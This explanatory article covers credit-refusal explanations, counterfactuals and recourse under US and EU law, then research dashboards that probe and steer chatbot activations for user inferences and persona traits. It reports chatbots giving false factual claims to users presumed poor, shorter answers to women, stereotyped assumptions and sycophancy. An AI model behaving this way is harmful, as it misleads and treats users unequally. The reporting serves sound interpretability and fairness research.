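The form can be completely true and still give her nothing she can act on. She is unlikely to change her occupation to get a car loan. The commentary allows lenders to name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also requires them to disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" when that was the actual reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

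Such reasons are more useful for finding mistakes. If an applicant has applied for no other credit this year but her letter mentions recent inquiries (lenders looking up her record), she has good grounds to suspect an error. The sample form also includes notice that she can get a free copy of her credit report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it. For this purpose, whether the reason is accurate matters much more than whether she can change it.

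The letter may also contain a second list, because another law requires a lender that used a credit score from an outside agency to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. According to the commentary, these factors do not count as the lender's own reasons for refusing. An applicant may therefore receive two short lists about two different calculations and have to work out which one explains the refusal.

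### The smallest change that would have led to approval

Wachter and colleagues proposed a more direct answer, called a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change to part of the applicant's data that would have led to approval, with everything else staying the same. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which makes it the easiest for the applicant if the size of a change is a fair measure of its difficulty.

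To find it, software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant, x′, who is close to the real one, x, but gets the desired score, y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, and λ sets the weight of the first term, which penalises a score far from the target. The second term penalises distance from the real applicant. In practice, the software solves the problem with a small λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

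Distance needs a definition, because a dollar and a year have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how spread out a feature is. If it is $8,000 for income, half of all past applicants earned within $8,000 of the median. Suppose that this is the case at the lender above, and that the MAD for length of employment is two years. The applicant has 40 points and needs 50, and she could have reached 50 in several ways:

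| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10,000 / 8,000 = 1.25 |
| Two more years in the job | 30 + 20 = 50 | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
| $5,000 more income and one more year | 35 + 15 = 50 | 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 |

The smallest change that would get her approved is two more years in the job, so the letter would state that the lender would have approved her if she had worked there for four years instead of two. With λ at 0.01, the search would have stopped after one extra year, at 45 points, because going further would have increased the distance penalty by more than it reduced the shortfall penalty. With λ at 0.1 the search reaches 49.5 points, and with λ at 1 it reaches 49.95.

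The mixed change never has the smallest total here. Adding up absolute changes tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which Wachter and colleagues wanted because such explanations are easier to communicate. The applicant does not need to know how the model works, and the same calculation is possible for a neural network with millions of weights.

The counterfactual gives both a direction and an amount, which the sample form lacks. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that it also serves a different purpose from principal reasons, which justify a decision by listing the factors that counted most against the applicant. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, so it may omit a more serious factor that would have taken a larger change to overcome.

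### Where the advice goes wrong

Nobody can become younger or undo a bankruptcy, so researchers usually restrict the search for counterfactuals to features that people can change. This improves the advice but can hide grounds for a complaint. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The nearest counterfactual changed the race of some black students but not of white students, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. If the software had excluded race because nobody can change it, the students would have seen only advice about grades. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations could mislead people into thinking that they controlled their fate. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged also doesn't show that race had no influence, because each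 counterfactual covers only some of the facts that affect the decision.

Other changes are impossible in practice. Wachter and colleagues note that a nearly identical calculation can find tiny alterations to a photograph that make image-recognition software mislabel it. People can barely see the alterations, but the new picture appears to fall slightly outside the range of real images. A search for the most similar applicant who would be approved can likewise produce an unrealistic one, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for fifteen years.

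There may also be several correct answers, and their ranking depends on the lender's past customers. If the MAD for income were $12,500 instead of $8,000, the extra $10,000 would have a distance of 0.8, and the same model would give the same applicant the opposite advice. Neither figure measures how hard it is for her to earn more or to wait. Barocas and colleagues suggest using the actual money, effort and time a change takes, but these vary from person to person and the lender doesn't know them. To find out, the lender would have to ask about her health, family and plans, which few people want to discuss with a bank.

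Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals so that applicants can choose. This seems better than guessing which one suits them, but lenders have a reason to resist it. An applicant told that either $10,000 more income or two more years in the job would be enough can work out that the lender treats a year in the job as equal to $5,000 of income. With enough such answers, people could reconstruct the model. But a lender that offers only one counterfactual can choose whichever suits it. For instance, it could describe how to qualify for a high-interest loan, which may not help the applicant get a cheaper one.

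The most damaging problem is that actions have side effects. Suppose the lender advises the applicant to earn $10,000 more, and she finds a new job that pays $40,000. Her income is now worth 40 points, but her length of employment has gone back to zero, so her total is still 40. She has done what the letter recommended, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed in her old job for a year and got a raise of only $5,000, she would have passed. Barocas and colleagues describe both cases. The explanation was faithful to the model and she read it correctly, but it described a change in her data rather than an action, so the failure came at the last of the five steps from model to decision.

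Researchers therefore distinguish counterfactual explanations from algorithmic recourse, which is advice about what to do. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a homeowner whom a bank could approve if he extended his mortgage from 10 years to 20, which he can arrange. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a shift from finding the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the decision to finding the least demanding set of actions that would cause the necessary changes. This requires a causal model of how one change affects others, such as how changing jobs resets the length of employment. Lenders rarely have a complete one, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites work on giving recourse when causal knowledge is imperfect. It also describes attempts to train the credit model itself so that refused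 applicants in different groups can reverse the decision with similar effort.

Even good causal advice may go out of date, because lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession or when borrowers have changed their behaviour. If our applicant waits two years and reaches 50 points, but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 55, she will be refused again. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter's team wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended change. This would protect applicants but sometimes oblige lenders to make loans that their newer data suggest people can't repay. A promise with an expiry date, printed in the letter, might be a reasonable compromise.

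In some models, increasing a feature helps an applicant only up to a point. Two to four years in a job might raise her score, for example, while five or more might lower it. An applicant who overshoots the target could then end up worse off than before. Lenders can prevent this by requiring the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

### The law in December 2026

American lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, but regulators have withdrawn some of their advice about AI. In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on refusals that involve complex algorithms. In the second, it stated that lenders could not rely on the sample checklist if the reasons listed there did not specifically and accurately describe the real ones. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents. It did not dispute the content of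 any of them in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

The withdrawal has a limited effect because the regulation's own appendix covers many of the same points. Under *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender does not meet the requirement by ticking the closest reason on the form. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A lender whose model relies on an unusual factor therefore still has to name it.

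The CFPB (2026) amended Regulation B again in April, effective July 21. The amendments concern lenders' discouragement of applicants, special credit programmes, and whether the Act covers disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. They do not address the content of refusal letters, but they may still matter to applicants who want to contest a refusal. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that they severely weaken the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

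European law gives applicants a broader right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right of this kind, but the EU Court of Justice took a different view in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). In that case, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her creditworthiness. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet withheld some details of its method as a trade secret.

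According to the CJEU's press release, the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made, and that the explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge it. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides what the person may see.

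The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover every case where a person makes the final decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the organisation to tell her how to get a different result.

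Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*, but it is unclear how much an applicant can demand before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The amendment also postponed the main requirements for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amended text on EUR-Lex exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps its old model might therefore be able to argue that Article 86 never applies to it, although the GDPR might still apply.

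### What applicants make of the reasons

Researchers have mostly tested these explanations by asking people for their opinions. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. Participants in one study rated several types of explanation directly, and different participants in another study rated the same explanations with a questionnaire. Participants rated directive explanations, which spell out specific steps, the most actionable.

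That result supports giving people actions instead of altered data, but participants could not check whether the steps would work. "Find a job that pays $10,000 more" is clear and specific, but it would have left our applicant with the same 40 points. A questionnaire on actionability can detect problems with how advice is displayed or read, but not whether the advice is bad.

The user studies reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* found that people generally consider counterfactuals more actionable than scores for each feature, especially after an unfavourable decision. But a counterfactual that doesn't suit their needs may be worse than the scores. People also prefer personal plans to generic ones and are more satisfied when they can state their preferences. This is a good reason to ask applicants a simple question, such as whether they could wait a year, before choosing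 which change to recommend.

One of the reviewed studies also found that people's acceptance of the automated decision was strongly associated with how reasonable the recommendation seemed. How actionable it seemed made a difference only at the low end of the scale, which suggests that people mainly care whether they can follow the advice at all. But acceptance is a doubtful measure of success. If a lender has confused an applicant with somebody else, a reasonable-sounding recommendation could persuade her to spend two years improving her finances when she should have disputed her credit report.

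None of these studies followed applicants after a refusal to see whether they corrected an error, appealed, or qualified later, so the results cannot show that counterfactuals lead to better actions than the old list of four reasons. Lenders could test this fairly cheaply because they already send the letters and keep the records. They could randomly assign refused applicants to different lawful letters and count the successful disputes, new applications and approvals over the next two years. They would also need to count missed payments, since an applicant who learns how to pass the model but then can't repay the loan is worse off than if the lender had refused her again.

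## A dashboard showing what a chatbot infers about its user

Chatbot users may get different answers depending on what the software infers about them, and may never learn that it inferred anything. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed a dashboard that displays these inferences during the conversation, much as a car's dashboard displays its speed.

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes the origin of the idea. Fernanda Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what she should wear to a formal work event. Portuguese speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they address, and ChatGPT addressed her as a man and recommended a suit. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms. An English speaker might have got the same advice for the same reason, but the grammar would not have shown which gender ChatGPT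 had assumed.

Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network held an internal representation of the user, which they called the User Model. They also expected to find a System Model, which would represent the chatbot's own state, such as whether it was writing fiction or being deceptive. They described their argument as "tentative and untested" and had no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

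Viégas and Wattenberg also recognized that some accurate readings might be unwelcome. Seeing a programming assistant's estimate of their skill could reassure some users and insult others. Gender matters for advice on clothes, but software that infers people's gender causes many problems. Viégas and Wattenberg did, however, think unstable readings were worth showing. The cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the software doesn't perceive the road perfectly. Similarly, a chatbot display that switched back and forth between "child" and "adult" could prompt a user to mention her age.

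### Reading a presumed age from activations

In 2024, Yida Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues at Harvard built TalkTuner, a working dashboard that shows a chatbot's inferences about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It ran on LLaMa2Chat, which Meta had released openly, so the team could read the model's activations. Others have since built displays of the chatbot's own traits, as in *Neural Transparency* (2025).

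To train probes for these attributes, the team needed conversations with users whose attributes it knew. It had language models write them, with instructions to reflect a particular kind of user. After each conversation, the team added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at that point. A linear probe then turned the activation into a score between 0 and 1:

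p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the activation and w is a list of weights that the probe learns from the labelled conversations. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. Each category, such as "older adult", has its own weights.

Suppose an activation held only three numbers, (2, −1, 1), and the weights for "older adult" were (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weighted sum would be 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which the formula would turn into a score of 82%. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same and takes almost no time, so a dashboard can repeat it after every message.

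The probes did well on synthetic conversations kept out of their training data, but it is less clear how much this shows about the chatbot. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reanalysed the TalkTuner data and found that a classifier given only the text of the conversations predicted every attribute almost as well as the probes did. If synthetic older users always mention grandchildren, for example, a program can identify them without access to the chatbot's internals.

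This doesn't prove that LLaMa2Chat inferred nothing about its users. Everything it could know about them came from the text, so no probe could have found more information than the text contained. But the probes' accuracy can't distinguish a model that infers the user's age from one whose activations only record the user's vocabulary. The text-only classifiers' scores also fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg compared conversations written by different language models, so the classifiers had apparently learned, in part, how one model tends to portray people.

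### Changing the presumption

Better evidence comes from steering. If a direction in the activations represents the user's presumed wealth, pushing the activations along it should change the chatbot's answers. As *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, Chen's web page for the project, explains, the team added a probe's weights to the activations, multiplied by a strength N:

x′ = x + N·w

In the three-number example, adding the weights once gives (2.5, −0.5, 2) and raises the score for "older adult" from 82% to 95%. The score has to rise, because adding w to x always increases w·x. A higher score doesn't show that the chatbot will now write for an older person, so the team had to check its answers to 30 questions per attribute.

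As the team pushed harder towards "upper class", LLaMa2Chat recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars, although the conversation stayed the same. The chatbot's factual claims changed too. When the team made it presume that a user was poorer, it told her that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. Suggesting a cheaper itinerary might have helped someone on a tight budget, but a user's income doesn't affect whether direct flights exist.

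The probes that read attributes most accurately were not the best ones for steering, so Chen and colleagues trained a second set, called control probes, to change the answers. A reading probe can rely on anything that correlates with a user's age in the training conversations, including things that don't affect the chatbot's answers. It also reads the activations just as the chatbot is about to name the user's age, which is a different task from recommending a car. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found a similar gap with another method. One middle layer was often enough to read an attribute, but they needed all the layers to change the model's behaviour reliably.

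In TalkTuner, the percentage on the screen and the button beside it use different directions in the activations. The successful steering shows that the button affects something the chatbot uses, but only indirectly supports the percentage.

### What 19 users made of it

The dashboard sat next to the chat window and listed the categories for each attribute, such as child, adolescent, adult and older adult for age, with their percentages. The percentages updated as the conversation went on. Users could pin an attribute to the value they wanted using a control beside each category, then regenerate the last answer to see what changed.

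Chen and colleagues tried the dashboard on 19 people, mostly with a background in science. Its accuracy improved as the conversations progressed, and after six turns it was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were, by Weaver's description, students. If all of them were adults at university and half were women, a display that always showed "adult", "college-educated" and "female" would have been right 83% of the time. A group that included schoolchildren, pensioners and people who left school early would have been a much harder test. The average also leaves out socioeconomic status, the attribute behind the answer about Hawaii.

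Participants' comments were mostly favourable. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and said they would like to use it again, nine called it engaging or interesting, and seven said without prompting that it made the chatbot more transparent. Being able to change the readings increased their sense of control. Some used the controls to look for bias and noticed, for example, that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers to women than to men.

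That discovery is probably the best argument for the pinning control. The control lets someone ask the same question as a man and as a woman, which produces the kind of contrast that Miller found people look for in explanations. A list of scores could not have shown the difference in the answers. But a single comparison can mislead, since chatbots often word an answer differently when they generate it again. Establishing a bias requires repeating the comparison several times, which the display did not do for users.

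Seeing biased answers often lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, which was reasonable and arguably a success for the interface. More worryingly, participants tended to trust the chatbot more when the display described them correctly. A chatbot that correctly identifies a user as a 22-year-old woman may still be wrong about her tax return, so a dashboard with accurate descriptions could lead users to rely on the chatbot too much.

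The dashboard also made some people uncomfortable. One participant pointed out that a poorer user might find it unpleasant to have to mark her own status as low. Another disliked the idea of the AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen". But hiding the display would not stop the chatbot from making assumptions about users, and one user said that if the chatbot's model of them was always there, they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

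A study of this size is good for finding out what can go wrong with a design, so the remark about marking oneself as poor is useful even if only one person made it. The study is much weaker evidence of how common a reaction is. Eleven out of 19 is 58%, but even with a random sample of the public, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths, and science students at one university are far from a random sample. Seven participants mentioned transparency, but the other twelve may have noticed it too without bringing it up.

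The study did not test whether people made better decisions with the dashboard. The Hawaii question would make a good test. Researchers could give people a chatbot that assumes they are poor and see whether those with a dashboard are more likely to check the claim about flights. They would also need questions where the assumption makes no difference, to see whether the display makes people suspicious of everything. The doubts about TalkTuner are mostly about measurement. It made acting, one of the five steps from model to action, unusually easy by putting the control right next to the reading.

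### Synthetic users and real ones

The most obvious problem with synthetic conversations is that a language model asked to write like a woman or a poor person will draw on stereotypes. The team ran into this when it included non-binary as a gender category. The generated conversations conflated being non-binary with sexual orientation, and the probes trained on them reproduced the error. The team removed the category, which avoided displaying a false idea of non-binary people but meant that the dashboard could only describe them as male or female.

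Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that TalkTuner's training data makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes, because most of its information about users was stereotypical. They instead trained their probes on plain introductions, such as "I am a 16-year-old". They also built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which the simulated user either stated their identity or only mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group.

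All three newer models tested, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, picked up on the stereotypes. After conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked to write a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

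Stating one's identity helped but did not always prevent errors. When users gave their gender and then talked about interests associated with another gender, Llama's probe showed the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. With Gemma, users who had introduced themselves as non-binary scored higher for the stereotyped gender than for their own, which a dashboard without a non-binary category could not have shown.

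These results make a good case for looking inside the model, because asking the chatbots directly revealed little. In the conversations where users had not said who they were, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to questions such as "What is my race?". But in neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying the user as a child. The models may really have assumed this, or the probes may have failed on longer conversations because they were trained only on introductions.

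Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether steering could correct the presumptions. Pushing a model towards the group the user had named worked very well, though pushing too hard made it answer with only the group's name. Pushing it towards "no information" did not work. When asked for stories or recommendations, the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. So a control like TalkTuner's can help users correct what a chatbot presumes about them, but it may not help those who want it to presume nothing.

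Real conversations also contain fewer clues about the user than synthetic ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged 1,983 attributes that software had extracted from the conversations of 77 users. They rejected or were unsure about far more of the attributes from real conversations than from synthetic ones.

### Right about the user or right about the chatbot

TalkTuner's 78% measures how often the display matched the participants. But the display is supposed to show what the chatbot infers about them, and that inference can be wrong. If the display shows "male" to a woman, either the probe has misread the chatbot's inference, or the probe has read it correctly and the inference is wrong. She needs to know which, because the chatbot's answer may be fine in the first case, but she should look at it again in the second.

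Choi and colleagues dealt with this by measuring what they call revealed belief. They ended a conversation with a request, such as one for a made-up Wikipedia summary of the user, and recorded which gender the model wrote. They compared this with the output of a decoder, a second language model they trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. On real conversations with a small Llama model, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. A dashboard needs this closer match to the model's belief, because it is meant to show what the chatbot infers, even when the inference is wrong.

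Even at 73%, more than a quarter of the readings are wrong, and that figure is for an attribute with few possible values, in conversations chosen because the model behaved consistently. The reference measure was also hard to obtain. When the researchers asked the model for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation was about. They found only two requests that worked for gender, and none for other attributes. Linear probes trained on their synthetic data did worse than the decoder when the conversation format changed, so a dashboard that relies on such probes may be less reliable on the varied text people type.

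### From prototype to product

The Harvard team's dashboard was still a prototype in December 2025, when Weaver described it. The products people use have a more limited feature that lets them read and delete memories, which are facts the system has stored from earlier conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these memories from inferences. "Asked for help with a sick-leave email" is a memory, whereas "feels under pressure to work while ill" is an inference. A user who deletes the memory can't be sure that the chatbot won't draw the inference from her next message.

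Monteiro's team built a tool that shows people what a language model infers about them from their exported ChatGPT history, without reading any activations. The model notes facts and draws conclusions from them, each linked to the messages it came from. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 conclusions about themselves. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one conclusion that made them uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or because they didn't think the system should know it.

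The links to messages let people check why a conclusion appeared, which TalkTuner's percentages do not. But this tool shows what a language model could work out from the conversations, not whether ChatGPT presumed the same thing when it answered, so it would not have explained the masculine grammar or the missing flights. That limitation matters when someone wants to understand a particular answer, though it may not matter for questions about privacy.

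Another approach is to let people set their preferences instead of their personal traits. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) tested interfaces that steer a model's activations towards a user's preferences. In one version, people chose between sample answers before the conversation, and the software adjusted the steering strength to match their choices. Someone looking for a cheap holiday could then ask for one without declaring her social class, which would avoid the discomfort that TalkTuner's participant described.

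Companies tend to keep their models' activations private, so most users will get a dashboard like TalkTuner only if their chatbot's provider offers one. Participants in a 2025 workshop on the project wanted companies to give users access to the traits inferred about them, and wanted future research to use real conversations. They also worried that people could misuse such dashboards. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, accept that a readout might help someone push a chatbot into harmful behaviour, but compare it to a speedometer, which is worth having even though it may tempt some drivers to speed. They add that roads can have speed limits because cars have speedometers, and suggest that regulators could set limits on chatbots if the readings were standard.

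Commercial interests may be a bigger obstacle than misuse. Monteiro and colleagues found that people were fairly comfortable with a chatbot company using inferences about them, but much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps doing so. Weaver quotes an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's chatbot infers how much a customer will spend from friendly conversation. The customer would benefit greatly from being able to see and lower that estimate, but the dealer has a strong incentive to hide it.

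## Charts that forecast and track a chatbot's personality

TalkTuner showed people what a chatbot inferred about them. Viégas and Wattenberg had also wanted a display of the chatbot's own state, and Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab have since built two. *Neural Transparency* presents the first, which forecasts a chatbot's personality from its instructions, before it has written anything. The second updates the forecast after every user message.

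The first chart is for people without technical training who set up their own chatbots. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins, and may not foresee its side effects. For example, a prompt that asks for a supportive companion may produce a sycophantic one, which agrees with the user even when she is about to do something harmful. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the project, Pataranutaporn calls the chart "something like a brain scan for AI".

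### Turning contrasting prompts into a score

To measure a trait such as empathy, the team has a language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts. One pair contrasts "compassion and genuine care" with detachment. Under each of the ten prompts, the chatbot answers 40 questions, such as how it would support a friend who has just lost a job. Another language model rates the 400 replies for empathy, and the team discards those that don't fit their prompt, such as a cold reply given under the compassionate prompt.

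Software records the chatbot's activations at one layer and averages them over each reply. The trait vector, v, is the average for the empathetic replies minus the average for the cold ones. Suppose an activation held only three numbers, and the averages were (3, 1, 2) for empathetic replies and (1, 2, 0) for cold ones. The vector would be (2, −1, 2).

To score a new system prompt, the software takes the activation a at the last word or word fragment of the prompt, just before the chatbot would start to reply. It then calculates how far a extends in the direction of v:

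s = a · v / ‖v‖

The dot product a · v is a weighted sum like the one in TalkTuner's probes, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, here √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If the new prompt produces the activation (2, 1, 3), the dot product is 4 − 1 + 6 = 9 and the score is 9/3 = 3. The chatbot doesn't have to write any replies to get this score, so a user can revise her prompt and see a new forecast quickly.

Raw scores mean nothing to a user, and their range differs from trait to trait. The team therefore had a language model write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible, and used the most extreme scores as the ends of the scale. If the highest empathy score was 5, the chart shows a score of 3 as 60% for "empathetic" and zero for "unempathetic". If the lowest was −4, it shows a score of −1 as 25% for "unempathetic" and zero for "empathetic".

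A figure of 60% for empathy means that the score is three fifths of the highest one the team managed to produce. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of replies that will be empathetic, or the chance that the chatbot will be.

The chart is a sunburst, a circle with wedges pointing outward. Each wedge stands for one label, such as "empathetic" or "toxic", and a higher score makes it longer. An inner ring groups the labels by colour, with green for desirable, red for potentially harmful and grey for neutral. Hovering over a wedge shows the label's definition, its percentage and the opposite label. The team chose a circle over a list because people pay more attention to items at the top of a list.

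### Weak scores on a confident chart

The first chart covered eight traits of a small Llama model. To test the scores, the team had a language model write 25 system prompts per trait, each expressing the trait at a level from 1 to 5, and checked whether the scores rose with the level. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the scores explained by a straight-line fit to the intended level.

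| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | 0.34 |

The chart still displayed hallucination with a wedge and a percentage, like the other traits. Someone who wanted to know whether her companion would make things up saw a precise figure. She could not have told from the chart that the measurement was poor, with about two thirds of the variation in the score unrelated to the level the prompt was meant to produce.

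The team suggests that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that refusals leave fewer usable examples of harmful traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) had similar trouble when they tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models. One model refused to write any "evil" replies, so the usual method produced no vector for that trait. The researchers label such traits "intractable" and report them as a finding. A chart for the public could similarly leave a wedge blank when the score behind it is poor.

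Shorter prompts also tended to get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A user who adds a harmless sentence to her prompt might therefore see the wedges shrink and conclude that she has made the chatbot blander.

### Eighty people design a companion

In the first experiment, the team asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. After participants predicted the chatbot's traits, 42 saw the chart and the other 38 saw a list of trait definitions. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt at any time.

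The best-known result is that people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits. (The team left out a sixteenth, "toxic", because no prompt activated it.) Participants expected their chatbots to be more honest, encouraging, factual and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. In the interview, Pataranutaporn says that people underestimate potentially harmful traits like sycophancy, but sycophancy was the only harmful trait they significantly underestimated. Participants made these predictions before anyone had seen the chart, so the result helps show whether people need such a tool but doesn't test whether this one works.

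The figure of eleven out of fifteen also overstates the problem. The fifteen labels are the ends of eight scales, so a participant who expected too much honesty and too little sycophancy made one mistake that counted twice. Participants rated each scale from 0 to 10, and splitting it into two labels left only about five steps for each. The researchers acknowledge that this conversion may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. The "factual" label is also the opposite end of the hallucination scale, whose score was unreliable.

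Participants' predictions correlated positively with the scores on all fifteen labels, at 0.68 for empathy. Participants had a fair idea of which prompts would make a chatbot more empathetic, but their predictions of how much differed from the scores.

The effects of the chart were small:

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
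| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Arrived at the desired character (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and even that is doubtful because the group with the chart had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session did not differ between the groups (p = 0.437). The final chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups. Users still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. The abstract in the 2026 Intelligent User Interfaces conference proceedings gives the same main results.

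Participants may have changed little because they were already happy with their chatbots. A prompt for a kind companion usually produces something acceptable, and the average participant wrote fewer than two versions. The chart also gave people little help in deciding what to change. One participant found that editing the prompt altered the character "more than I anticipated" and that small adjustments were hard. A long red wedge shows that something may be wrong, but not which sentence of the prompt to rewrite. The team suggests highlighting the phrases that most affect a score and adding cognitive forcing, which makes users think about the chart before moving on.

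At least one person noticed the kind of warning the chart was meant to give. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that they had low priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. But the score is so unreliable that this one match could easily be luck.

### A chart that changes with the conversation

A forecast based on the system prompt can go out of date because a chatbot's behaviour may drift during a conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore recalculate the scores from the whole conversation so far each time the user sends a message. They moved to a larger Llama model and reduced the list to six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The R² was at least 0.90 for all six, although toxicity and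 sycophancy needed a second attempt with more sample replies and a better model to rate them.

The new formula divides by the squared length of the vector:

s = a · v / ‖v‖²

In the three-number example, the score falls from 3 to 9 / 9 = 1. This makes the raw scores of different traits easier to compare, but the chart still shows 60% because the highest possible score also falls by a factor of three, from 5 to 5/3.

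A drift panel below the sunburst plots one trait as a line of dots between its two opposite extremes, with one dot per turn. Clicking a dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that preceded the change. After each turn, the software also makes the trait that moved most pulse on the screen and posts a "Behavioral Swing" notice in the chat. Some trait always moves most, so users may get a notice about a trivial change.

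When the team simulated user messages designed to make the chatbot more sycophantic, its sycophancy score rose by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. Either the chatbot didn't become much more sycophantic, or the score failed to detect the change.

In the experiment, 246 people each took part in two sessions with two different chatbots, in random order. One was a formal, obedient assistant and the other a bold role-playing character. Participants read the system prompt, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes, and rated the traits again. Nobody had a chart in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

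| Condition | Participants | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 81 | Names and definitions of the traits |
| Static | 85 | A sunburst based on the system prompt, which never changed |
| Updated | 80 | A sunburst redrawn at every turn, the drift panel and the cues |

The researchers divided the ratings by 10 and compared them with the activation scores, using the root mean squared error:

error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

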